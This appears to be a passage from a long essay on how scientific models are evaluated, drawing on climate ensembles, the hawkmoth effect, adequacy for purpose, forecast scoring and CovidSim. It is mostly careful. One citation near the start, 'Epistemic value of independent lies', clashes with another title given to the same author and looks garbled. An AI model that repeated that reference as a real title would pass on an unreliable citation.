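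Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, raises a more serious difficulty. Moving molecules explain why real grains of stone jiggle, but the sensitivity of the real climate cannot by itself explain a program's output. The explanation must also state that both models are adequate for detecting that sensitivity. If their cloud formulas contradict each other, a scientist may think that at most one of the models can be adequate, in which case the proposed explanation is false. If the scientist instead thinks the difference between the formulas is irrelevant, the second model was bound to agree, and its agreement rules nothing out.

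Harris illustrates this with a detective who knows that only one person in a room can have witnessed a murder. If everyone in the room names the same suspect, the detective cannot explain their agreement by supposing that they all saw the murder. But if one of them certainly did see it and tells the truth, the suspect must be guilty. Harris accepts that agreement is good evidence here, so her argument is more of a problem for Schupbach's account of *why* agreement matters than for people who rely on agreement. However, the detective knows that there is a witness in the room, whereas modellers seldom know that at least one of their models is right about the question they are asking.

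### Thirty models worth two

Climate scientists rely heavily on agreement between models. Schupbach cites a survey by Pirtle and colleagues, who found 118 articles in six leading climate journals that treated such agreement as a reason for confidence. Harris, in *Epistemic value of independent lies*, describes a long dispute over what "independent" means in Levins's phrase and whether agreement confirms anything. Statisticians have an exact answer, at least for averages.

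Suppose $N$ models estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

If the errors of 30 models each have variance $\sigma^2$ and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average has variance 0.517$\sigma^2$. Averaging about 1.9 independent models (1/0.517) would give the same variance. Adding more models hardly helps, because at this correlation the variance can never fall below half of $\sigma^2$.

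| Correlation between errors | 30 models are worth | Typical error of the average, if each model's is 1 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 independent models | 0.18 °C |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 0.36 °C |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.72 °C |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.95 °C |

The models' results do not reveal the problem. With a correlation of 0.5, they typically differ from their average by only about 0.7 °C, because the error they share moves them all in the same direction. Someone who assumed their errors were independent would divide 0.7 by the square root of 30 and report a typical error of 0.13 °C for the average, less than a fifth of the real one.

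Climate models are related to one another. In 2013 Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman drew a family tree of climate models from their simulated temperature and rainfall. Models from the same research centre, or with the same atmospheric component, were close together on it. In 2023 Peter Kuma and colleagues traced the history of the models' code and identified 12 main families among 167 models. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that 24 models contained about as much information as eight independent ones. They found similarities even between models from different centres, so keeping one model per centre would not have produced an independent set. Research groups at different centres read the same papers and face the same limits on computing power. Many adopted Arakawa's scheme for the wind, for instance.

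Models can share code without sharing errors. If two programs both contain the correct law of gravity, for example, that similarity does no harm. The harm comes from correlated errors, and scientists can measure that correlation only where they have observations. For the climate of 2090, they have to assume that today's correlations are a guide.

In her 2011 paper "When Climate Models Agree", Wendy Parker asked what would justify trusting a prediction because an ensemble agrees on it. One justification, like the detective's, would be a reason to think that at least one model is right about the prediction, either because the ensemble covers the plausible ways of representing the climate or because similar ensembles have usually included the right answer. Another would be that agreement is much more probable if the prediction is true than if it is false, as in the calculation with the cloud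 formulas.

Parker concluded that nobody had shown these conditions to hold for the interesting predictions of the climate ensembles of the time. Research groups contribute the models they happen to have, so nobody has chosen the ensemble to cover the plausible alternatives. There is also hardly any record of predictions over many decades. The predictions may still be true, and scientists may have other reasons to believe them. Elisabeth Lloyd, for example, points out that 14 global models all include greenhouse gases as a key cause of warming, and treats their agreement as support for that cause. The number of models adds little here to the laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, which do not depend on any climate model.

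### The demon's apprentices

Where models or runs disagree, it is tempting to read probabilities off the disagreement. If a weather centre runs its model from 50 slightly different starting states and 35 of the runs produce rain, the obvious forecast is a 70 per cent chance of rain. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that such probabilities can be badly wrong if the model's equations are even slightly wrong. In outline, their argument is this:

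1. The equations of practically every model differ at least slightly from the way the target system really changes.
2. Forecasters who admit this assume that a model close to the truth will give probabilities close to the right ones.
3. That assumption fails for a simple nonlinear model, one in which effects are not proportional to their causes.
4. A general mathematical argument suggests that most nonlinear models have the same weakness.
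5. Therefore, people should not base decisions on a nonlinear model's probabilities until someone shows that this particular model is an exception.

The example for the third step concerns fish in a pond. The demon of the title, borrowed from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, knows the true law and the exact starting population. His Senior Apprentice knows the law but can measure the population only roughly. The Freshman Apprentice has the same rough measurement and a slightly wrong law. If $x$ is this week's population as a fraction of the maximum, the Freshman calculates next week's as

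$$y = 4x(1 - x).$$

The true law in the paper simplifies to $y - 0.02\,y(1-y)$, so the Freshman's figure for the following week is never wrong by more than 0.005.

Frigg and colleagues started 1,024 simulated ponds close to the true population and followed them under both laws. The two sets of results overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they barely overlapped, and the true population was among the Senior's results. A smaller calculation, in which the apprentices know that the population starts between 0.2999 and 0.3001, shows the same thing.

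| Weeks | Freshman's range | Range under the true law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.537 to 0.538 | 0.539 to 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 to 0.023 | 0.025 to 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.314 to 0.327 | 0.339 to 0.352 |
| 8 | 0.420 to 0.475 | 0.319 to 0.372 |

By the eighth week the Freshman gives zero probability to any population below 0.42, although the true population is certainly below 0.38. Frigg and colleagues call such forecasts "worse than useless". Running the model from more starting states would not help, because every run uses the same wrong law. The main point of *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, by Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, is that ensembles of starting states deal well with uncertainty about the start but not with errors in the model's structure. The group calls the damage from structural error the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny change to the starting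 state alters the later weather.

### How far the argument reaches

How much harm structural error does depends on how precisely the Freshman knows the starting population. If he knew only that it was between 0.29 and 0.31, his ensemble would cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1 by the eighth week, and so would the Senior's. His forecast would then be as uninformative as the Senior's, but it would no longer be misleading. Structural error is most dangerous when people know the starting state well enough to expect a precise forecast.

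Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, contrast two readings of the argument's scope. The fish example concerns the state of the pond in a particular week, as a weather forecast concerns a particular day. Climate scientists mostly ask about averages over decades, which depend much less on the starting state. The corresponding question about the pond is how full it is on average over many years. The Freshman's answer is a half, and the true answer is about half a per cent lower, so on this question a nearly correct law gives a nearly correct answer.

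That reply works for this pond, but it does not show that long-run averages are always reliable. The doubling rule, run on a computer, gave a long-run average of 0 instead of 0.5. Greenhouse gases also push the climate into conditions for which there are no past averages to compare with.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, dispute the fourth and fifth steps. The general argument relies on a mathematical property called structural stability. A model is structurally stable if every slightly altered version behaves in the same qualitative way, so that relabelling the model's states could turn it into the altered version. Frigg and colleagues treat the lack of this property as the counterpart of chaos, except that the small changes are to the model rather than to its starting state.

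Nabergall and colleagues reply that the comparison fails. In a chaotic system, in the usual sense of the term, *almost every* nearby starting state leads to an error that grows quickly. But a model lacks structural stability if even *one kind* of nearby model behaves differently, and the difference may take a long time to matter. To claim that almost all nearby models go wrong, one would need a way to measure the size of a set of models, and mathematicians have a natural measure for sets of starting states but not for sets of models.

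The pond example itself supports them. The Freshman's law and the true law behave the same way qualitatively, and a suitable relabelling of populations turns one into the other. Their forecasts still diverge, so a lack of structural stability cannot be the cause.

Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural error sometimes does more damage than chaos. A week or more before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, the European weather centre's ensemble predicted very accurately where it would come ashore, while the American ensemble predicted that it would head out to sea. The differences between the two models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting state. They add that, in modellers' experience, small changes to a weather or climate model usually make little difference. They conclude that scientists have to examine the evidence case by case, and that the mathematics does not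 put a general burden of proof on modellers.

This seems right about the mathematics, but examining a case requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. Weather forecasters get new outcomes every day, whereas nobody can yet observe the climate of the 2090s.

### Three readings of an ensemble

Suppose 20 climate models, run with the same future emissions, project between 2 and 5 °C of warming by late this century, and three of them project more than 4.5 °C. People interpret such an ensemble in at least three ways.

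| Reading | More than 4.5 °C | More than 5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Probability distribution | 15 per cent probable | Very improbable |
| Lower bound on uncertainty | Cannot be dismissed | Cannot be dismissed either |
| Set of possibilities | Possible | Not shown to be possible or impossible |

The 15 per cent would be justified if the models were like random draws from a population centred on the truth, or if the truth were like one more draw from the same population as the models. But research centres do not choose models at random, and several of the 20 may be versions of the same program. If one centre had submitted three copies of its hottest model, the count would still give 15 per cent, but from a single result.

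David Stainforth and colleagues proposed in 2007 treating the spread as a lower bound on the full range of uncertainty, because errors that the models share could make the real range wider. This avoids the false precision of the 15 per cent, but it assumes that scientists cannot rule out any model in the ensemble, which is wrong if some models warm faster than other evidence allows. A lower bound also doesn't tell a planner how much wider than 2 to 5 °C to make the range.

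On the third reading, each run shows only something that might happen. Gregor Betz distinguishes possibilities shown to be consistent with what we know from those that have been described but not ruled out. He doubts that a run can establish the first kind, because climate models contain assumptions known to be false. The cycles that appear when the logistic equation is solved with long time steps are an extreme case, since the equation itself makes them impossible. Joel Katzav nevertheless thinks that most assessments of climate models should aim to show that results are real possibilities, meaning that they are compatible with the basic way the world is and not excluded by our knowledge.

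For some decisions, it is enough to know what could happen. An engineer can check whether a sea wall would survive the water level that goes with 4.5 °C of warming without knowing how probable that level is. But whether a higher wall is worth its cost depends on how likely the extra height is to be needed.

### Next week's weather and the climate of the 2090s

Weather forecasters use the probability reading, but they do not simply count runs. Leonard Smith points out in *Predictability past predictability present* that we observe only one outcome for each forecast, so nobody can check a single forecast distribution directly. Forecasters can instead collect all the days on which they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain and see whether it rained on about 70 per cent of them. Raw ensembles have often been too narrow, so weather centres correct them statistically using past forecasts. Some also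 add random changes to the parametrisations during each run to represent errors in the model. The resulting probabilities are trustworthy for common events such as rain, but less so for rare ones such as a hurricane on Sandy's unusual path, because there are few past cases to check.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, combines different ways of interpreting the spread of model results for late this century. In its 2013 report, it took the range that contained the middle 90 per cent of the models' results for global temperature and gave it a probability of at least 66 per cent. The panel thus treated the range as too narrow, much like a lower bound on the uncertainty, but still stated a probability. In its 2021 report, it combined simulations with observed warming and other evidence. For a scenario with very high emissions,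 it gave a probability of at least 90 per cent to warming of 3.3 to 5.7 °C by 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900. These probabilities depend on the emissions scenario, and the panel did not say how probable each scenario is.

Local projections are harder to defend as probabilities. The British government's 2009 projections gave probabilities for squares 25 kilometres wide. To allow for structural error, the scientists compared their own model with other climate models. This comparison can reveal only errors that the models do not share. For changes such as regional rainfall, the panel's 2021 report instead uses maps that mark where at least 80 per cent of models agree on the direction of change, and where most of them show a change that stands out from natural variability. Agreement among 80 per cent of related models does not mean that the change has an 80 per cent probability.

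Thompson and Smith call the imaginary world in which a model's results are true "model-land", and they describe two ways out of it. One is to test predictions repeatedly against outcomes the modellers had not seen. The other is for experts to judge how far the model is likely to fall short. Weather forecasters can mostly use the first. Climate scientists can use it for some quantities over a few decades, but for the 2090s they must rely largely on expert judgement.

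## Whether a model is useful for its purpose

An expert who thinks a climate model's projected warming may be off by half a degree still has to decide whether that matters. It matters a great deal for predicting the decade in which warming will pass 2 °C, but hardly at all for predicting whether the Arctic will warm faster than the tropics. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that people should judge every model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose.

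### One success or many

Oreskes and colleagues recommended saying that observations "confirm" a model. Parker objects that it makes little sense to confirm something everybody knows is partly false. People who think a good fit confirms the whole model may also trust results that the fit has no bearing on. Scientists can instead confirm a hypothesis about the model, such as that it is adequate for predicting tomorrow's temperature to within two degrees.

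Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a particular instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. Suppose someone runs the coffee program to find out whether the coffee will be below 60 °C after twelve minutes. The program gives 57.2 °C, and the coffee is below 60 °C. The program was adequate in that instance, even if the coffee was in a paper cup and the value of $k$ was wrong.

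A model is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve their purpose. Parker's example is a model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. The model is adequate if forecasters who follow their usual procedure, in a climate like today's, are very likely to predict correctly whether the sea will exceed hazardous levels at certain places in the next 48 hours. The likelihood required can depend on how important the purpose is. A model can be adequate by luck in one instance, but hardly for a type of use, unless the type is so narrow that it covers only a few cases.

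A model either is or isn't adequate in these senses, whereas fitness for purpose comes in degrees. To compare two coffee programs, one could rank three goals: predicting the temperature to within five degrees, within two and within one. A program that almost always comes within one degree is fitter than one that almost always comes within two.

Whether a model is adequate depends on the combination of target system, user, method, circumstances and goal. A model with very accurate equations may explain nothing to a user who cannot follow them, and a delicate physical model may fail because the building vibrates. These factors can even affect how the model should represent its target. For example, under Newton's law, the coffee cools from 90 °C to 71.9 °C in six minutes. Suppose the thermometer reads two degrees high, so the user enters a starting temperature of 92 °C. The exact solution then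 gives 73.3 °C, and the cruder program with two-minute steps gives 72.5 °C. The cruder program is better for this user because its error partly cancels the thermometer's.

In a 2014 study that Parker discusses, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues evaluated a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. The model had to be accurate enough about floods and droughts, fast enough for them to explore many policies within a five-year programme, and transparent enough for them to explore the options with the people affected.

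### How this differs from judging accuracy

An evaluator can judge a model's accuracy one part at a time, such as its temperatures or its rainfall. Adequacy for a purpose is harder to divide up, because a large error in one component may do no harm if another component reliably compensates for it. The evaluator therefore needs some idea of how the model is supposed to achieve its purpose before counting such an error against it. Modellers may also leave out a process deliberately to find out how much it contributes.

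The setting of a test matters too. A model that represents the atmosphere accurately should fit accurate observations in any setting. But a forecasting model that is merely adequate may do well with the usual starting data and badly when a weather centre has fewer observations.

Sometimes how a model is built is enough to rule it out. A climate model that treats the ocean as a motionless slab of water cannot show how currents will change. Otherwise, the most direct test is to use the model many times in the intended way and count the successes. Testing a model of a reactor leak this way would require many leaks, so engineers might instead check it against releases of other materials in other places. If those places were flat and the reactor stands among hills, success in these checks is only weak evidence that the model will work for the reactor.

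### Objections to the view

An evaluator has to consider all five factors, so it may often remain unclear whether a model is adequate. This seems true of precise predictions of climate many decades ahead, which is one reason Joel Katzav prefers to ask whether a model's results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is also a purpose, and recommends looking for an easier purpose whenever the original one can't be achieved. That is reasonable as long as people announce the change. If they choose the easier purpose only after a model has failed, and still quote its results as predictions, they can use Parker's view to excuse the failure, just as they could use "all models are wrong".

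Another objection is that, on this view, a highly accurate model can be judged inadequate because its users are careless, when the users seem to be at fault. Parker answers that the model is inadequate only for that use, and that the best remedy may be to change the method or train the users. Scientists often need to know whether a model will work with the imperfect methods they have.

A critic might also say that accuracy is what matters in the long run, since faster computers will remove most of the practical limits. Parker agrees that accurate models are desirable for many purposes, but points out that human understanding will still be limited.

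Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, argue that people should judge data, like models, by their purpose. A rain gauge, for instance, may collect the wrong amount of water in a strong wind. One meteorologist corrects the reading for the wind to estimate the rainfall, while another, who already knows the rainfall, uses the same reading to estimate the wind. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that the people who produce data are often not the people who use them, which can prevent adequacy for purpose from being a good way to evaluate data.

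Wallis's example comes from research on microbiomes, the communities of microbes in places such as the gut. Researchers use programs to infer from DNA which microbes a sample contains. There is no single correct way to do this, so programs may use different criteria for what counts as evidence of a microbe. *Metagenomics tools employed in microbiome research, 2018-2023, per peer-reviewed publications* (2024) tried to document these criteria but could not, because published papers describe their methods too inconsistently.

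Suppose a laboratory's program discards any microbe that makes up less than a thousandth of a sample. That may be fine for the laboratory, which wants to compare common species, but someone who later searches the same data for a rare disease-causing microbe will wrongly conclude that it is absent. A defender of the adequacy view can correctly say that the data were inadequate for the second purpose. However, neither party could tell, because the laboratory did not know about the later search and the later user did not know about the threshold. An engineer who downloads rainfall projections from a climate model built by strangers has the same problem. The definition of adequacy therefore still holds, but the challenge shows that people can apply it only if producers record their choices.

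### Models that warm too much

Climate scientists recently had to decide whether a group of models was good for some purposes and bad for others. The question arose over climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 18 per cent of the latest generation of models had a sensitivity above 5 °C, and that 27 per cent were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation. A 2020 review of other evidence, including temperature records and ancient climates, had estimated a 66 per cent chance that sensitivity was between 2.6 and 4.1 °C. Studies also found that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and that those tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it too.

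But according to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference paper, the hot models represented physical processes in sophisticated ways and did well on a range of tests, and their developers considered them at least as good as their predecessors. Scientists gave them less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. If scientists had thought of quality as a single property, they would have had to trust the models for everything or for nothing. The paper presents this selective weighting as a case of judging adequacy for purpose.

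For its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used studies that weighted models by how well they matched past warming, and combined them with an emulator tuned to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. This lowered the projected temperature for 2100 by between 0.2 and 0.7 °C compared with a plain average of the models, depending on the emissions scenario. However, the panel could produce such adjusted figures only for global temperature and sea level. Someone studying local rainfall still had to decide what to do with the hot models. The scientists writing in Carbon Brief recommend different treatments for different purposes:

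| Purpose | Treatment of the hot models |
|---|---|
| Estimating the likely climate in a given year | Leave them out |
| Describing a world that is 2 °C warmer | Keep them, and look at each model's climate when it reaches 2 °C |
| Studying unlikely but severe outcomes | Keep them |

For the first purpose, they suggest keeping only models whose transient climate response, the warming reached when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled, is between 1.4 and 2.2 °C. The rule discards about 40 per cent of the models but reproduces the panel's global projections. For the second purpose, it doesn't matter whether a model reaches 2 °C too early, although planners then need a separate estimate of when the real world will get there. The method is weaker for effects that depend on how fast the warming happens.

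Leaving out hot models also discards whatever they get right. *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models* (Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, 2022), a letter to *Nature*, opposed the advice to leave them out. *Regional impacts poorly constrained by climate sensitivity* (Swaminathan, Schewe and colleagues, 2024) found that in this generation of models, changes in the conditions that drive floods, droughts and wildfires are generally not correlated with climate sensitivity. It concludes that selecting models by sensitivity alone is unjustified and may lead people to underestimate the risks. Even the scientists who proposed the rule accept that future drought in the south-west of North America has little to do with sensitivity.

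New evidence about warming can also make a judgement of adequacy out of date, even when neither the model nor its purpose has changed. Satellite measurements show that the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy that arrives from the Sun and the energy that leaves, grew between 2001 and 2023. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb, 2025) reports that models with *low* sensitivity fail to reproduce this trend. A rule based mainly on past temperatures may therefore have kept some models that are too cool.

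### What makes a forecast good

Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, a later handbook chapter with the same main title, lists uncertainty about how to quantify a model's quality among the obstacles to evaluation. Weather forecasters have worked on this for longer than most. In a 1993 essay called "What Is a Good Forecast?", the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three kinds of goodness:

- *consistency*, the match between a forecast and what the forecaster really believes;
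- *quality*, the match between forecasts and what happens;
- *value*, the benefit to people who use the forecasts to make decisions.

A forecaster lacks consistency if they believe the chance of rain is 70 per cent but announce 90 because viewers complain more about unexpected rain than unexpected sunshine. An accurate forecast for a desert that nobody visits has quality but no value.

A good scoring rule can reward consistency and quality together. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is

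$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecaster believes that the probability is $q$, the score to expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when $p = q$. An honest forecast therefore has the best expected score, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. For a forecaster whose belief is 70 per cent, the expected score is 0.21 for saying 70, 0.25 for saying 90 and 0.30 for saying 100. Scoring by the absolute difference between $p$ and $o$ would not be proper, because it would reward exaggeration. The same forecaster's expected score would be 0.42 for saying 70 but only 0.30 for saying 100.

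### When a forecast is worth following

A score does not measure what a forecast is worth to a particular person. Suppose a damaging frost happens on 5 days in 100 and causes a loss of 100 if a grower has not protected the crop. A forecasting system predicts 80 per cent of the frosts and gives false alarms on 10 per cent of the other days. Protection prevents the whole loss, and its cost varies from grower to grower.

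The system issues warnings on 13.5 per cent of days: 4 per cent with frost (0.8 × 5) and 9.5 per cent without (0.1 × 95). It misses frost on the remaining 1 per cent. If protection costs $C$, a grower who follows the forecasts expects to spend, per day,

$$0.135\,C + 0.01 \times 100.$$

| Policy | Daily expense if protection costs 10 | If protection costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 5 | 5 |
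| Always protect | 10 | 40 |
| Follow the forecasts | 2.35 | 6.4 |
| Follow perfect forecasts | 0.5 | 2 |

Using the same forecasts cuts one grower's expense by more than half but costs the other more than doing nothing would. Frost follows only about 30 per cent of warnings (4 out of 13.5), so a warning is worth acting on only if protection costs less than about 30. But if protection costs less than about 1.2, it is cheaper to protect every day than to rely on a system that sometimes misses a frost.

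Counting correct forecasts would have been misleading. The system is right on 89.5 per cent of days, while a useless forecast that never predicted frost would be right on 95 per cent.

Giving probabilities instead of plain warnings can help both growers. Suppose that 4 of the 13.5 warnings in 100 days are strong and 9.5 are weak, and that frost follows 3 of the strong ones and 1 of the weak ones. The chance of frost is then 75 per cent after a strong warning and about 10.5 per cent after a weak one. A grower should protect whenever this chance is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss, which is 10 per cent for the first grower and 40 per cent for the second. The first should therefore act on every warning, as before, and the second only on the strong ones. The second grower's average expense would be 3.6 a day (0.04 × 40 + 0.02 × 100), compared with 5 for never protecting.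 The calculation assumes that growers care only about their average expense. A grower whom a single lost crop would bankrupt may sensibly protect more often.

In *What is an Adequate Model?*, Weil (1983), a management consultant, applied similar reasoning to business models. He rejected fixed standards of fit and argued that a model's value depends on what better information is worth to the decision maker, so beyond some point further accuracy isn't worth its cost. He also wanted a model to be believable, specific enough to act on, and right. But he called senior decision makers the most important judges, and concluded that successful models are persuasive. People are more likely to use a persuasive model, but only the results can show whether using it was worthwhile. In the frost example, the second grower might find the warnings entirely convincing and still lose money by following them.

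### Fifty years of climate projections

Some projections of global warming are now old enough to check. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two trends included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

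A projection can fail because the model's physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate these causes, Hausfather and colleagues also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences. They multiplied each ratio by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. For example, a model that projected 0.8 °C of warming from a forcing of 2 watts per square metre would give 1.48 °C. If the real forcing was only 1.5 watts per square metre and the world warmed by 0.6 °C, observations would also give 1.48 °C, although the projected warming was a third too high. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

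Whether it is fair to allow for errors in the assumed forcing when judging a model depends on the model's purpose. The middle scenario in a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues projected too much warming, but it was consistent with observations once Hausfather and colleagues allowed for the difference between the assumed and actual forcing. This is good evidence about the model's physics, but a planner who used the projection in 1988 to estimate how warm 2017 would be would still have expected too much warming.

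Several models from the 1970s got the temperature right because their errors cancelled out. The atmosphere in these models responded to forcing immediately, with no heat absorbed by the ocean, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. They also included only carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. In Parker's terms, they were adequate in that instance, but nobody could have relied on the errors to keep cancelling under other emissions.

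Hausfather and colleagues also calculated a skill score that compares each projection's error with the error of predicting no change. In its simplest form it is

$$1 - \frac{\text{error of the projection}}{\text{error of predicting no change}}.$$

If the world warms by 0.18 °C per decade, a projection of 0.20 scores 0.89, and any projection between 0 and 0.36 scores above zero, which means it beats a forecast of no change. Scoring above zero was an achievement in 1970, after about three decades without much warming. By 2001, extending the recent trend would also have beaten "no change", so the trend would have been a better comparison for the later models.

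The main comparison left out the panel's 2007 report because ten years of observations were too few. That report projected warming of about 0.2 °C per decade for the following two decades. According to Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming*, human activities had warmed the world by 1.37 °C by 2025, up from 1.0 °C in 2017, and temperatures are now rising by 0.27 °C per decade. This is faster than projected, but it does not yet show that the 2007 models were too insensitive. Countries have also cut the sulphur pollution that used to reflect sunlight, and a fair test of the models' physics would have to allow for that.

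This record supports using climate models to project global temperature a few decades ahead. It is much weaker evidence that they are adequate for other purposes, such as projecting regional rainfall.

### CovidSim

In an epidemic, people may need a model long before it has any such record. CovidSim is an agent-based simulation from Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London, who adapted it from their earlier model of pandemic influenza. Its simulated people live in households, go to schools and workplaces, and infect one another. On 16 March 2020 the group published results that the British government used, among other advice, in deciding how to respond to Covid-19:

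- If nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour, about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die, and the demand for intensive-care beds would peak at more than 30 times the supply.
- If people with symptoms stayed at home, their households went into quarantine and the over-70s reduced their contacts, deaths would fall by about half. The demand for beds would still be about eight times what hospitals could provide.
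- Only stricter measures, which would have to continue on and off until there was a vaccine, could keep the demand within capacity.

A week later the government announced a national lockdown.

The figure of 510,000 was an estimate of deaths if Britain did nothing. Britain did a great deal, so the far lower death toll in the first wave does not show that the prediction failed, as critics have often claimed, and it is not evidence that the figure was right either.

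The scenarios with strict measures are easier to compare with events. In October 2020 Ken Rice, Graeme Ackland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reported in the *BMJ* that CovidSim would have forecast the later data well if it had started with a reproduction number of about 3.5. The March report had mainly used 2.4. The reproduction number here is the average number of people one infected person infects at the start of an epidemic. The rerun suggests that the model's structure was good enough to describe the first wave, but it is weaker evidence than a successful forecast because Rice and colleagues already knew what had happened.

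Programmers criticised the code, which was old and poorly documented. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran a cleaned-up version and reproduced the report's main results. His run was a useful check on the published numbers, but it did not validate the model.

In 2021 Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and colleagues published a sensitivity study of CovidSim in *Nature Computational Science*. They identified the 19 of the program's 940 parameters that affected the results most, then ran an ensemble in which these 19 varied together. The relative uncertainty in the output was up to three times that in the inputs, so if the inputs were uncertain by 20 per cent, the predicted deaths could be uncertain by 60 per cent. About two thirds of the variation came from three parameters: the delay before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolate,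 and the effect of social distancing. Even with this variation, the ensemble did not match the observed deaths well. Edeling and colleagues concluded that modellers had to consider the model's structure and the scenario as well as uncertainty about the parameters.

This is strong evidence that CovidSim was inadequate for predicting the number of deaths under a given policy to within, say, 20 per cent. It may still have been adequate for showing that an uncontrolled epidemic would overwhelm hospitals. If the demand for beds was 30 times the supply, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. The conclusion about milder measures had a smaller margin, a factor of eight, and depended more on how people would behave. The report assumed that frightened people would not stay at home unless ordered to. If they had, the peak would have been lower. The policy debate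 depended largely on this assumption, and varying the other parameters could not settle it.

### Value judgements in modelling

CovidSim also brought a philosophical debate about values to public attention. According to the value-free ideal, scientists may let moral and political values influence which questions they study, but not which conclusions they accept. Richard Rudner objected in a 1953 paper that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

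A forecaster who can tell the two growers only "frost" or "no frost" must choose how probable frost has to be before giving a warning. A threshold of 10 per cent suits one grower and 40 per cent suits the other, so no threshold is neutral between them. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. This works well for frost but is harder for CovidSim, whose modellers had no trustworthy probabilities for hundreds of parameters and had to settle on values within days. When the evidence leaves a choice open, a modeller who fears too many deaths more than an unnecessary lockdown has a reason to choose a more pessimistic value. A defender of the value-free ideal can answer that the modeller should report the whole range instead, and the sensitivity study shows that this is partly possible. But someone still has to decide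 which parameters to vary, and by how much.

Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, trace the disagreement to an assumption about the aim of assessment, which both sides usually leave unstated. If scientists assess a hypothesis only for its truth, only signs of truth are relevant. Moral and political values are not signs of truth, because convenience does not make a hypothesis more probable. Anyone who thinks these values belong in assessment must therefore hold that it has some aim besides truth. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, similarly argue that good theories should also help people to understand and manage the world.

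Lusk and Elliott propose adequacy for purpose as a framework on which both sides might partly agree. Values help to determine the purpose, including how accurate the results must be and how quickly people need them. Whether a model achieves that purpose is a factual question. If a decision is due tomorrow, for example, a program's ability to run overnight is evidence that it is adequate for that decision, but not that its results are true. Wishful thinking is still a mistake, because wanting a model to be adequate does not make it adequate.

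This division of labour is clearest when somebody states the purpose before building the model, as with the storm surges. Stephanie Harvard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2022 that values also enter when scientists choose what to represent, and that the risks of this choice differ from the risk of accepting a false hypothesis. CovidSim calculated infections, hospital beds and deaths, but not lost schooling, lost income or the effects of isolation. The March report stated that it did not consider the economic or ethical implications. These omissions did not make the results false, but a minister who saw only the curves for beds and deaths had no figures for the other harms to weigh against them.

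The choice among the outcomes that CovidSim did calculate also mattered. Adding school closures to the milder measures reduced peak demand for beds, the main concern in March 2020. But when Rice and colleagues ran the same program, they found that adding school closures increased total deaths over the whole epidemic. Fewer people caught the virus in the first wave, so more were still susceptible when the measures ended and a second wave began. Which policy looks better therefore depends on whether the purpose is to protect hospitals in the spring or to minimise total deaths. Total deaths also depend more on later events. The simulations did not include a vaccine, and if one arrived before the second wave, postponing infections would save lives.
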